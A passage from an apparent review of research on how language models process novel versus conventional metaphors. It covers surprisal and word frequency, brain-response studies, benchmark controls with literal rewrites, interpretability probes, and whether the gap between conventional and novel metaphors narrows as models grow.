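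A model that ignored context would give every word a probability equal to its overall frequency, so its surprisal would equal the word's rarity. The smallest Pythia model came close to this early in training. After 128 training steps, when it had processed less than a thousandth of its training text, its surprisal had a correlation of .95 with rarity in that text. Its correlation with novelty peaked at the same point at .62, almost as high as the correlation between rarity and novelty. As training continued, surprisal's correlations fell to .61 with rarity and .45 with novelty. The model had probably learned how common words are before it learned much about how context affects them.

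Surprisal's correlation with a word's rarity in general English also fell as the models grew, from .57 for the smallest Pythia model to .40 for the largest. So surprisal predicted novelty best in the models and at the training stage where it correlated most strongly with rarity.

The published correlations allow a rough estimate of what surprisal adds to rarity. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after we remove what each shares with a third. If N is novelty, S is surprisal and R is rarity in general English, it is

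r(NS without R) = [r(NS) − r(NR) × r(SR)] ÷ √{[1 − r(NR)²] × [1 − r(SR)²]}

Controlling for word rarity, the correlation between surprisal and the crowd's novelty scores is (.453 − .664 × .572) ÷ √[(1 − .664²) × (1 − .572²)], or about .12, for the smallest Pythia and about .07 for the largest. Surprisal contains a little information about the crowd scores that rarity doesn't, but rarity accounts for most of the original correlation. Controlling for rarity also shrinks the difference between the smallest and largest models from .14 to about .05.

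### Why the trends point in opposite directions

Momen and colleagues had already suggested that word frequency explains the two opposite size trends. In the corpus, the words people rate as novel are usually rare, so a model whose surprisal mostly reflects rarity matches the ratings well. Larger models use context better and can often predict even a rare word, so their surprisal depends less on rarity and matches the ratings less well.

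In the Lai sentences, the same 104 words end both the conventional and the novel metaphors, so word rarity alone would not distinguish the two kinds (an AUC of exactly .5 and a rank-biserial correlation of 0). Only the part of surprisal that depends on context can separate them, so models that use context better should separate them better. The GPT-4o sentences also use each word ten times conventionally and ten times in a novel metaphor.

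Similarly, surprisal from smaller models often fits people's reading times better than surprisal from larger ones. Oh, Yue and Schuler argued in 2024 that this is because larger models are better than people at predicting rare words. Momen and Zarrieß therefore warn against concluding that small or briefly trained models predict words in a more human way, and they don't think larger models are poor at estimating how predictable a word is.

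The frequency explanation is convincing for the corpus, but less well tested for the Lai sentences. Momen and Zarrieß used only corpus data, and they examined stages of training only for the smallest Pythia. Running the checkpoint from step 128 on the Lai sentences would test the explanation directly. If the checkpoint's surprisal is little more than a frequency count, its rank-biserial correlation should be close to zero.

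Rarity could also affect the Lai results through the AUC, which compares every novel sentence with every conventional one, even when the words differ, as with "attacked" and "digest". The rarer word may have higher surprisal just because it is rarer. Researchers could avoid this by comparing each word only with itself, as in the two sentences ending in "sank". If larger models still did better, their advantage would come from context and not just from being less affected by rarity.

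### Surprisal and brain responses

Surprisal might still help explain how people process metaphors, even if it is a poor measure of novelty. *Strong Prediction* by Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), a study of language in general, reports that surprisal from GPT-3 accounts for several known effects on the N400, a brain wave that is typically larger when a word fits its context badly. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* points out that the N400 also responds to word frequency, so separating frequency from context is a problem here too.

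Mangiaterra (2026) avoided this problem in her doctoral thesis, *Computational Tools as Participants and Models in Metaphor Research*, by using the same words in metaphorical and literal sentences. She and her collaborators recorded brain activity from 55 Italian speakers as they read 80 pairs of sentences. For instance, "stars" appeared in "in hard times hopes are stars that light the soul up" and in a sentence about lights in the night sky. Metaphors produced a larger N400 than the literal uses between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word, then a more positive wave, the P600, between 600 and 800 milliseconds.

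The study compared three measures as predictors of these waves:

- Surprisal, from four language models.
- Semantic similarity, which compares a list of numbers representing the word's meaning with the average of the lists for the words before it.
- A "pragmatic" measure of how much a reader has to infer about what the speaker meant, which combines semantic similarity with people's familiarity ratings.

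Only surprisal significantly predicted the N400. Surprisal and the pragmatic measure both predicted the P600, but semantic similarity did not. Mangiaterra concludes that readers first register that a metaphorical word is unexpected and later infer what the speaker meant.

The first part of this conclusion has better support than the second. The pragmatic measure is only an indirect measure of inference, and because it includes familiarity ratings, its effect on the P600 might come from familiarity. Surprisal has a similar problem. It averaged 20.75 for metaphors and 15.43 for literal sentences in the model that fitted the brain data best, but readers also found the metaphors less familiar and less meaningful. In an analysis that combines both types of sentence, surprisal could partly be a proxy for any of these differences.

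To check this, the thesis also analysed metaphors and literal sentences separately. None of the three measures significantly predicted either wave within either type. This doesn't rule out an effect of surprisal. Its estimated effect on the P600 was 0.36 within metaphors and 0.35 within literal sentences, close to the 0.38 for both together, but the separate estimates were less precise. Mangiaterra adds that the sentences within each type may have been too similar to reveal differences.

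These results compare metaphorical sentences with literal ones, not novel metaphors with conventional ones. The Lai sentences would suit that missing comparison well, since they already come with brain recordings and with surprisal values from 16 models.

### Unexpected but understood

Even a perfect measure of how unexpected a word is wouldn't show whether a reader understood it. Lai and colleagues asked 146 people to complete the study's sentences with the first word that came to mind. People gave the actual last word 9 percent of the time for literal sentences, 4 percent for conventional metaphors, 2 percent for novel metaphors and 1 percent for anomalous sentences. Novel metaphors were almost as hard to predict as anomalous sentences, but people in the brain-recording experiment rated the novel metaphors as making more sense.

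Lai and colleagues also divided the novel metaphors by how much sense each participant thought they made. Brain responses to the more and less sensible ones didn't differ reliably, so there was no sign that an easily understood metaphor caused less surprise at its last word. With only 24 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Afterwards, participants had 20 seconds to type the meaning of each novel metaphor. The researchers judged from the answers that all 104 could be interpreted, but they didn't analyse the answers formally.

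The same distinction applies to models. Pedinotti and colleagues contrast "an ambassador is a peacock", which suggests a showy person, with "an ambassador is a fish", which suggests nothing in particular. Both "peacock" and "fish" are unexpected here, and a model could even give "fish" the lower surprisal because it is the more common word. BERT did give creative metaphors higher probabilities than nonsensical sentences on average, so probability contains some information about whether a sentence makes sense, but not enough to judge a single sentence.

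Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked people and language models to judge sentences from five datasets, to separate truly nonsensical sentences from odd ones that would make sense in a suitable context. Surprisal can't replace these judgements, because a model gives a word its probability before the reader or the model has had to interpret it. As Momen and colleagues note, interpreting a metaphor also means connecting its source with its target.

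Low surprisal doesn't guarantee understanding either. A model can easily predict "bucket" after "kick the" and still fail to recognize when the phrase is meant literally.

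## Do correct answers show that a model understood the metaphor?

A correct answer is good evidence of understanding only if the model had no easier way to find it. In 2025, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri argued that models' scores on metaphor tests depend more on sentence length and how many words the sentences share than on whether they contain a metaphor. Their results support the point about shared words better than the point about length, and also count against the idea that metaphor is especially hard for models. Other researchers have found internal states that influence whether a model calls a sentence metaphorical, but they have not shown that these states help the model work out what a new metaphor means.

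### The same inferences with and without metaphors

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second. For example, "He absorbed the costs for the accident" implies "he paid for the costs for the accident", but does not imply "he absorbed the sunlight after the accident".

The 4,315 pairs came from five collections. In four of them, including Fig-QA, people or models wrote many of the sentences specifically for a test, often by replacing only the figurative words. The fifth, Meta4XNLI, takes its sentences from general tests of inference, and annotators marked the metaphors afterwards. In one of its pairs, the model must judge whether "The Great Depression hit California hard" implies "California's economy has always thrived".

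As a control, the researchers had Cohere's Command R+ model rewrite every metaphorical sentence in literal words. They kept the original answer key. If metaphor makes these inferences harder, models should do better on the literal versions.

The table gives accuracy in percent, and its averages weight the five collections equally. These averages are calculated from the scores for each collection, because some of the paper's own averages leave out a collection.

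| Model | All five, original | All five, rewritten | Fig-QA, original | Fig-QA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.2 | 79.8 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.5 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.4 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.7 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 80.6 |

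On average, every model did slightly better on the original sentences, but on Fig-QA the four smallest models did better on the rewrites. Fig-QA's comparisons are meant to be new, so unfamiliar figurative language may have lowered these models' scores by a few points.

All these results come from a prompt that explained the task and gave two solved examples. With a shorter question and no examples, Llama-3-8B averaged only 47 percent on the original sentences. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri cite this kind of learning from the prompt as one reason not to credit models with an emergent ability to understand metaphor. But the fuller prompt also raised Llama-3-8B's average on the literal rewrites, from 52 to 80 percent, so it probably taught the model how to do the task and little about metaphor.

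### Do shared words explain the scores?

The researchers measured overlap with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. A lower distance means more overlap. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B, with values for the original sentences before each arrow and for the rewrites after it. Length is in tokens.

| Collection | Accuracy | Levenshtein distance | Average length |
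|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 → 88.6 | 6.1 → 24.2 | 7.3 → 8.1 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 → 87.6 | 12.4 → 35.2 | 9.1 → 9.7 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 → 88.6 | 101.4 → 108.4 | 16.0 → 16.7 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 → 86.7 | 23.6 → 37.2 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 → 80.6 | 27.3 → 36.3 | 7.0 → 7.6 |

Accuracy fell most in the two collections where rewriting reduced the overlap most, Figurative-NLI and IMPLI. That fits the researchers' account, although five collections are too few to establish a trend. The evidence that length matters is weaker. IMPLI's sentences grew the least and its accuracy fell the most, while FLUTE's grew the most and its accuracy fell by only two pairs out of 248. Meta4XNLI counts against both parts of the account, since it has by far the longest sentences and the least overlap, yet Qwen2.5-72B did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA.

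Word overlap also can't identify the right answer when both possible conclusions share the same words with the first sentence. In Figurative-NLI, "The company released him after many years of service" implies that the company "fired him", but not that it "hired him". A model that relied on overlap would accept both. High overlap more likely makes the test easier by leaving only one word to compare. A model that has stored "fired" as a meaning of "released" can then pass without working out what the sentence means.

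### Metaphors in the literal rewrites

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri examined the pairs that Qwen2.5-72B got right in the original and wrong after rewriting, and found that some of the rewrites were faulty. Command R+ had instructions to avoid metaphors, but it turned "Her mind is a steel trap" into "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", where "sharp" is a metaphor. It also wrote that spring "arrived", which is another metaphor.

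Other rewrites changed the right answer. "She was Channel's muse for seven years" (the misspelling is in the data) became "She worked as a model for Channel for seven years". Qwen2.5-72B then answered that this did not imply "She was Chanel's muse". The answer was sensible but counted as an error because the answer key still listed "yes".

Rewriting turned 375 right answers into wrong ones. Judging from the accuracies, it also fixed about 168 wrong answers, for a net loss of 207 right answers. The researchers don't say how many of the 375 came from faulty rewrites, so we can't adjust the scores for them.

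They take the leftover metaphors as a sign that models can't distinguish metaphorical from literal expressions. That conclusion goes too far, because "sharp" and "arrived" are so conventional that a human writer might use them without noticing. The more serious consequence is that the control partly compares one metaphor with another.

In the smaller literal control by Owers and colleagues, by contrast, models tended to do better on literal sentences than on figurative ones. The sentences and the task were different, but the contrasting result is a reason to suspect that the automatic rewrites lowered the literal scores.

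### What a small difference implies

Removing the metaphors rarely led to clearly higher scores, except for the small models on Fig-QA. This is evidence that metaphor is not especially difficult for these models, at least in sentences like these.

These results also don't show a special skill with metaphor. Scores were probably higher on the metaphors than on the literal rewrites because the rewrites were longer, less similar to the sentences they were paired with, and sometimes wrong. It would be surprising if a model did better on metaphors than on good literal versions.

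A small difference between a model's scores on the metaphorical and literal versions doesn't show that it ignored the metaphors either. Someone who understands both "he absorbed the costs" and "he paid the costs" will draw the same conclusion from each and get the same score. A model that relies on word overlap could also get equal scores if the two versions overlapped equally with the second sentence.

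A difference near zero can hide a real drop in accuracy caused by metaphor. Suppose metaphor lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points, and faulty rewriting lowers its accuracy on the literal versions by 5. The model will then appear to do 1 point better on metaphors. To detect the 4-point drop, researchers would need people to answer both versions, so that they could remove or repair the faulty rewrites.

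### Changing the wording of the test

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the wording in several ways to see what models' success depends on. In one test, they gave Fig-QA items two more wrong answers, both rewordings of the original wrong answer. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", the right answer was that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm, and all three wrong answers said that it does.

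Seven models scored between 46 and 52 percent on questions with four options, where chance is 25 percent, although Ye and colleagues call these scores near chance. The result is still strange, because a model that interprets the blanket as cold should reject all three wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 51 percent here but had scored 91 percent on Fig-QA in its usual form. Such similar scores from such different models may point to a fault in the items or the scoring, so the result is weak evidence that rewording causes the models to fail.

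In the second test, the models listed twenty literal substitutes for a metaphorical word from a MUNCH sentence, once with the sentence and once without it. The score was 1 if the two lists shared any word, and otherwise depended on how similar their closest words were. Average scores ranged from 73 to 82 percent. Scores were lower for more novel metaphors, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, still produced lists that shared a word in more than half of these cases.

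Choosing substitutes from the word alone would help a model with conventional metaphors but mislead it on novel ones. However, one shared word out of twenty is a low threshold for overlap, and a good substitute in context is often an ordinary synonym. Ye and colleagues warn that such overlap doesn't show that a model ignored the sentence.

A third test replaced the metaphorical word with a related word that was the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated" for "The council appealed by case stated". All seven models detected more metaphors in the damaged sentences, and DeepSeek-R1's detection rate rose from 29 to 46 percent. The models may have taken any oddity as a sign of metaphor. But fewer than half of the original sentences had a damaged version, so the two scores cover different sets of sentences.

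### Looking for metaphor inside a model

Another approach is to examine what happens inside a model before it answers. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, studied models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- **Identification:** label a sentence such as "The wit is dry" as metaphoric or literal.
- **Interpretation:** judge whether a paraphrase is apt, as "The puzzle is difficult" is for "The puzzle is rocket science".
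- **Generation:** complete a text such as "The welcome was warm. The meaning of 'warm' is".

Given four solved examples, most models identified 75 to 93 percent of sentences correctly, though two scores were lower, at 65 and 46 percent. They judged 70 to 86 percent of paraphrases correctly.

To find where a model stores the information it uses, Li and colleagues ran it on "The wit is dry" and saved its internal state at every word and layer. They then ran it on "The skin is dry", replaced one state at a time with the corresponding saved state, and checked whether "metaphoric" became more probable. Replacing the state at the changed word or at the end of the prompt had a large effect, as one would expect. Replacing the state at the full stop after the sentence also had a large effect, and the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence there.

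At that full stop, the states for metaphorical and literal sentences fell into largely separate groups. The researchers subtracted the average literal state from the average metaphorical one to get a "direction" that they could add to the model's state or subtract from it. They measured the effect as a share of the original distance between the two kinds of sentence:

effect = (literal score after the change − literal score before) ÷ (metaphorical score − literal score before)

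The score is the average probability of "metaphoric" minus that of "literal". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treats literal sentences as it had treated metaphorical ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect on adjective sentences was 0.47.

The direction could reflect something other than metaphor. In the adjective sentences, metaphorical uses often have abstract subjects such as "wit" or "idea", while literal uses have concrete ones such as "skin". In the noun sentences, the metaphorical "The breeze is ice" differs in grammar from the literal "The breeze is cold". But the direction from the noun sentences had an effect of 0.67 on the adjective sentences, and the direction from the adjective sentences had an effect of 0.25 on the noun sentences. Neither abstractness nor grammar alone easily explains both results, so the model probably has some shared representation of metaphor,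 or of something close to it. The effects were much weaker in several other models.

### Did changing the internal states change behaviour?

Changing these states often changed the identification answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction changed 21 of 28 correct "literal" answers about noun sentences to "metaphoric". In the 70B version, it changed only 3 of 25.

Li and colleagues also reversed between 45 and 91 percent of a sample of wrong identification answers, depending on the model and method. The researchers already knew the right answers and pushed each model towards them, so the reversals don't show that the models understood more.

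For interpretation, the researchers calculated a separate direction from apt and inapt paraphrases. It clearly affected Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities, but in the four models for which they report changed answers, it changed at most 5 of 26 "inapt" judgements to "apt". This direction may represent agreement between any two sentences, including literal ones.

The effect of the changes is clearest in the generation task. Llama 3.1 8B normally explained "icy" in "The pavement was icy" as "extremely cold and slippery", but after the change it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". With the average-difference method, at a strength that worked well for most models, 26 to 52 percent of literal explanations became metaphorical, but only 3 to 28 percent of metaphorical ones became literal. The researchers suggest that it is easier to find a figurative meaning for warm coffee than a literal one for a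 warm welcome. A model labelled the explanations, and one of the researchers checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 79.

These experiments show that the internal states affect what a model writes. But interpreting a pavement as unfriendly is a misreading, so producing figurative meanings on demand is a different ability from recognizing when they fit.

The items probably include both conventional and less familiar metaphors, but they aren't labeled for novelty, and Li and colleagues don't compare the two kinds. The adjective metaphors are mostly stock phrases like "warm welcome". The noun metaphors come from Fig-QA, but ChatGPT shortened them. For example, a description of a bear as "the size of a whale after eating a smaller whale" became "The bear is a whale". This removed much of what made some of them new. The adjective and noun metaphors also differ in grammar.

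One study reports a difference that may be related to novelty. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) measured whether the state of a word such as "crushed" changed from layer to layer in one pattern, such as a slow drift over many layers, or in a mixture of slow and fast patterns. In all five models, metaphorical uses showed a slightly broader mixture than literal ones in the early to middle layers. Ten pairs of simpler and more complex literal sentences showed no such difference.

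Chakrabarti and colleagues found that the effect in GPT-2 Medium was about twice as large for 25 metaphors they had written as for 200 mostly conventional ones from the VU Amsterdam corpus (0.34 against 0.17 standard deviations). They suggest that less established metaphors need more coordination between layers. But one of their own examples, "The news crushed her hopes", is conventional. Natural sentences also vary more than matched ones, which by itself makes a standardised effect smaller. The researchers didn't test whether the models had interpreted the metaphors correctly.

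### How much should understanding require?

Ichien and colleagues had GPT-4 interpret poetic metaphors it had probably never seen, and they took its interpretations as evidence of an emergent ability. A model can't look up the meaning of a comparison that is new to it, so it must work the meaning out from what it knows about the two things being compared. We judge people in much the same way. When a student interprets an unfamiliar poem well, the teacher doesn't usually ask for further proof that the student understood it.

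A model can interpret a new metaphor correctly by using associations between its words, even though it can't have memorised an answer to the whole sentence. "This job is a hammer to the knees" may be new, but "hammer" and "knees" together suggest pain, which is enough to choose "brutal and difficult" over "easy and nice". Ye and colleagues therefore argue that high scores may come from both word associations and other cues, and that tests should check whether models still answer correctly when the wording and context change.

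There is some evidence that models can answer correctly for poor reasons. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could tell if memes had a figurative meaning, and found that correct answers didn't always come with explanations faithful to the meme. Tong adds that a reader must also grasp why someone used a metaphor, for instance to persuade or explain, and found that models still had difficulty inferring such intentions.

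The stricter standard is also flawed, because people use associations too. If Bowdle and Gentner are right that people understand most conventional metaphors by retrieving a stored meaning, a model that does the same is not falling short of human understanding. People also make more mistakes when wording is confusing. A fairer standard would require that rewording reduce a model's accuracy no more than it reduces people's, and would apply mainly to novel metaphors, where a stored meaning is not enough.

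### Controls for a convincing test

Such a test would start with conventional and novel metaphors that are equally apt and use equally common words. People would write a literal version of each metaphor, and other people would check that this version contains no metaphor and has the same right answer. The right and wrong answers should be about the same length and share the same number of words with the sentence. Each metaphor also needs a paired metaphor whose different source reverses the answer, as in Fig-QA, and several rewordings that keep the answer the same. Literal and nonsensical sentences would help identify models that interpret every sentence figuratively.

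The literal versions would also help to separate the effect of a new metaphor from the difficulty of its subject:

drop due to metaphor = novelty drop on the metaphors − the same drop on their literal versions

Suppose a model gets 95 percent of the conventional metaphors right and 84 percent of the novel ones, a novelty drop of 11 points. If it gets 97 and 92 percent on their literal versions, 5 of those points are unrelated to metaphor, leaving 6. Researchers would then subtract the corresponding figure for people who answered the same questions. If each of the model's four percentages were based on 500 independent answers, the standard error of the 6-point difference would be about 2.4 points, before adding the uncertainty in the human figure.

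## Does the gap close as models grow?

Larger models usually pick the right meaning of a new metaphor more often than smaller models of the same design. There is much less evidence that their accuracy drops less when a metaphor is new, or that they take fewer new metaphors literally. Most researchers have measured only accuracy on new metaphors, which can rise while that drop and the share of literal errors stay the same.

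In an invented example, a small model gets 70 percent of conventional metaphors right and 60 percent of novel ones, while a larger model gets 90 and 80 percent. The larger model is 20 points better on novel metaphors, but the gap between conventional and novel metaphors is still 10 points. If a quarter of each model's errors on novel metaphors are literal readings, then literal readings fall from 10 to 5 in every 100 answers, but only because the larger model makes fewer errors overall.

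### Accuracy within one family of models

The fairest comparisons available are between models from one family, which have much the same design but different sizes. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on Fig-QA rose with each size of GPT-3, from 59.1 percent for Ada to 62.9 for Babbage, 65.4 for Curie and 68.4 for DaVinci. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a single step could be partly luck, but the 9-point rise from Ada to DaVinci is too large to be explained by luck. The gap between the models and the human volunteers narrowed from 35 points to 26.

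*LMs stand their Ground* (Wicke, 2023) compared a smaller and a larger version of each of four kinds of model on 1,438 other Fig-QA sentences. The table shows these results alongside those of two later studies.

| Study and method | Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, likelihood | GPT-3 | about 0.35 → 175 | 59.1 → 68.4 |
| Wicke, likelihood | GPT-3 | about 0.35 → 175 | 59.4 → 66.7 |
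| Wicke, likelihood | OPT | 0.35 → 13 | 56.1 → 62.7 |
| Wicke, likelihood | GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX | 0.125 → 20 | 53.5 → 64.8 |
| Wicke, likelihood | GPT-2 | 0.355 → 1.5 | 59.7 → 60.6 |
| Owers and colleagues, likelihood | Llama 3.1 | 70 → 405 | 70.6 → 74.1 |
| Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, direct question | Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 70.9 → 81.6 |
| Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, direct question | Qwen2.5 | 7 → 72 | 74.9 → 85.2 |

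Accuracy rises in every row, although GPT-2's gain of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. The first five rows cover older models, from 2019 to 2022.

The same increase in size produces the largest gains where the researchers asked a direct question, but part of that gain may come from following instructions better. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found that their smaller models answered almost at random without solved examples and improved easily with them, while the larger ones were steadier across prompts. They suspect this is due to the models' extra training to follow instructions. The table's figures come from prompts with two solved examples, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

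Training can matter more than size. After training on other Fig-QA sentences, Ada scored 73.6 percent, higher than DaVinci, which is roughly 500 times larger but had no such training. RoBERTa, with only 350 million parameters, reached 90.3 percent after training on Fig-QA, while the much larger Curie reached 81.9. Liu and colleagues call the comparison between RoBERTa and Curie unfair, because RoBERTa was trained on the right and wrong paraphrases together and the GPT-3 models only on the right ones.

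*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* (Yakura, 2024) found a similar rise on a very small test. The test, designed to help diagnose children with what was then called Asperger syndrome, has five questions about metaphor and five about sarcasm, each with five options. The three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, got 1, 2 and 3 of the metaphor questions right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 4, close to the average of 4.1 for 199 children aged 8 to 10 without intellectual disability.

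No model got more than one of the five sarcasm questions right, while the children averaged 3.3. Guessing would get one right on average, so the models did no better than chance at any size. Five questions are too few to establish either trend, and the metaphor questions mix conventional and novel metaphors. There is some evidence that size can help with irony. When Owers and colleagues asked models direct questions about similes, all but the 405-billion-parameter Llama did significantly worse on ironic ones, such as "as gentle as a shark", than on straightforward ones.

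### Does the novelty drop shrink?

The Italian study by Mazzoli and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Across the four Minerva models, the correlation between a metaphor's familiarity and the model's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.21 as size increased. If the trend is real, larger models lose less accuracy when a metaphor is unfamiliar.

But the larger models were also trained on more text. From the smallest Minerva model to the largest, parameters increase about 21-fold, from 350 million to 7.4 billion, while the training text increases about 35-fold, from 70 billion tokens to 2.48 trillion. A larger collection of text will contain more rare metaphors, so the largest model may simply have been trained on more of the test's unfamiliar metaphors, or similar ones.

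Wicke's study offers a hint in the opposite direction. Wicke tested whether models are more accurate on Fig-QA sentences when the verb describes a bodily action. In an earlier experiment, people had rated how far each verb's meaning involves the human body, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Dance" scored 6.50 and "fade" 2.36. Accuracy correlated positively with this rating in all eight models. The correlation was statistically significant in the larger version of each model, but among the smaller versions only in GPT-3.

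Wicke suggests that bodily metaphors are easier because they are more established in the language. If so, a stronger correlation in larger models would mean that size helps more with conventional metaphors than with novel ones, and the gap between them would grow.

The evidence that the gap closes as models grow is weak. The correlations are all below 0.1, so the rating explains less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy. A significant correlation in one model and a non-significant one in another don't show that the models differ. The correlations furthest apart within a pair of models are 0.022 and 0.073, each with a standard error of about 0.026. In GPT-3, the smaller model had the slightly higher correlation. Wicke also didn't measure how conventional each metaphor was, only how common its verb is and how early people learn it. The verb may not be figurative, as in "she dances like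 a turtle", where the figurative part is the turtle.

In *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?*, Boisson, Ushio and colleagues (2024) compared metaphorical analogies with other analogies, rather than novel metaphors with conventional ones. They used multiple-choice questions from an American college entrance exam, such as "weave is to fabric what …", where the right answer is "write is to text". They classed 103 of the right answers as metaphorical and 239 as not.

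Under likelihood scoring, smaller models did worse on metaphorical analogies than on ordinary ones, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Flan-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, got 55.6 percent of the ordinary analogies right and 42.7 percent of the metaphorical ones. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 59.4 and 56.3 percent, and Mixtral 8x7B, from Mistral, got 50.6 and 50.5 percent.

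When Boisson and colleagues asked the models to choose an answer directly, the gap reversed, and all seven models tested this way scored 2 to 9 points higher on the metaphorical analogies. They report that three of these differences are statistically significant, but probably only because they counted the same questions several times with the options reordered. With 103 and 239 questions, a difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points. They suggest that the metaphorical analogies are more likely than the others to appear in ordinary sentences, which would make them easier for reasons unrelated to metaphor.

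The Fig-QA results of Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri also suggest that the gap closes as models grow. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 7.3 points lower on the figurative sentences than on their literal rewrites, but the 27-billion version scored 1.8 points higher. The smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 1.5 points lower on the figurative sentences, and the larger one scored 4.6 points higher. But some of the rewrites changed the correct answer, and the answer key wasn't updated. A better model is more likely to give the new correct answer and be marked wrong, which would lower the larger models' literal scores and exaggerate the trend.

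Even if the gap between conventional and novel metaphors clearly shrank in a larger model, the result would be hard to interpret if that model's scores were nearly perfect. Suppose a small model gets 70 percent of conventional metaphors and 60 percent of novel ones right, and a large model gets 95 and 91 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the small model's error rate is only a third higher on novel metaphors (40 percent, up from 30), while the large model's is four fifths higher (9 percent, up from 5).

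### Do literal readings become rarer?

The gap seems to close for conventional metaphors. On Comșa and colleagues' questions, the larger GPT-3 model chose the literal consequence far less often than Curie did, although Curie was probably guessing.

Literal readings might become more common as models grow, before they become rarer. In the short stories used by Hu and colleagues, the two weakest models showed no preference among the answers, two somewhat better ones favoured the literal answer, and DaVinci mostly chose the correct one. These models came from different families, so this is only a possible pattern.

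The Italian models showed no such improvement on less familiar metaphors. They gave slightly more literal answers as familiarity fell, and this tendency was about equally strong at every size. The larger Minerva models improved mainly by avoiding the opposite meaning.

Boisson and colleagues provide some evidence from metaphors that were certainly written to be new. They used 120 of Jankowiak's sets of three sentences, such as "failures are bruises" (a novel metaphor), "these marks are bruises" (literal) and "bottles are bruises" (nonsense). The models labelled all three sentences in each set, once for each of the six possible orders, which gives 2,160 labels per model. The table shows how many labels were right and how often a model confused metaphors with literal sentences and with nonsense.

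| Model | Right labels | Metaphor and literal confused | Metaphor and nonsense confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.1% | 127 | 141 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 81.9% | 90 | 253 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.6% | 127 | 345 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.0% | 80 | 117 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.8% | 179 | 450 |
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 79 | 89 |

All six models confused novel metaphors with nonsense more often than with literal sentences. The larger Mixtral model confused them with literal sentences less often than the smaller one did, but with nonsense much more often, and its overall score was slightly lower. The counts combine errors in both directions, so they include literal sentences that a model labelled as metaphors. A model could also mislabel a sentence without misunderstanding it.

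The wording of the prompt also affects literal errors. In *DAMETA*, Schneidermann, Nimb and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 Danish items, each with four paraphrases: the right one, a literal misreading, a wrong figurative meaning and a contradiction. When the prompt told the seven models that a word was a metaphor, the wrong figurative meaning tended to be the wrong answer they chose most often. When it did not mention metaphor, they chose the literal paraphrase more often. Literal errors could therefore become rarer from one study to the next just because the later prompt mentioned metaphor.

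*DAMETA* also grades each metaphor as established, intermediate or novel. Researchers could use it to test models of different sizes from one family, measuring their accuracy, how much it drops on novel metaphors, and how often they take metaphors literally. Comparing the models with people would need more human data, because Schneidermann and colleagues tested people on only 5 percent of the items, or about 45.

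Fewer literal readings are not always an improvement, because they can also come from a bias toward figurative readings, like the one some highly capable models show with familiar idioms.

### What else changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 scored 68 percent on Fig-QA and GPT-4 scored 91, and something besides size almost certainly contributed to the difference. Within the GPT-3 family, from Ada to DaVinci, accuracy rose by about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, another 23 points would require a model about four million times larger than DaVinci, though the rate might not stay constant as models grow.

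OpenAI had changed the training data and trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and to write answers that people rate highly. It did not publish GPT-4's size. Yakura took a parameter count from an online article, so GPT-4's size is a guess in a graph of accuracy against model size.

Training can make a large difference at a fixed size. In the labelling test, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got 89.0 percent of the labels right, while Llama 2 at the same size got 73.6 percent. Boisson and colleagues also mention that Webb and colleagues saw a sudden improvement on analogies with a version of GPT-3 from the time OpenAI began releasing models trained to follow instructions.

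The test format also changed, from likelihood scoring to a direct question. Llama-3.3-70B's scores under the two methods differed by 19 points, though the two tests used different Fig-QA sentences. That difference is nearly as large as the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The test format can even change which model scores higher. On the metaphorical analogies, Llama 2 70B scored 56.3 percent under likelihood scoring and Llama 3 70B scored 43.7 percent. When Boisson and colleagues asked the models for an answer instead, Llama 3 scored 62.5 percent and Llama 2 scored 49.5 percent.

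These influences can't be added up separately, because a direct question helps only a model that can answer questions. GPT-3 without instruction training might have gained little from one. Part of the new format's benefit therefore depends on the new training.

### A test that isolates size

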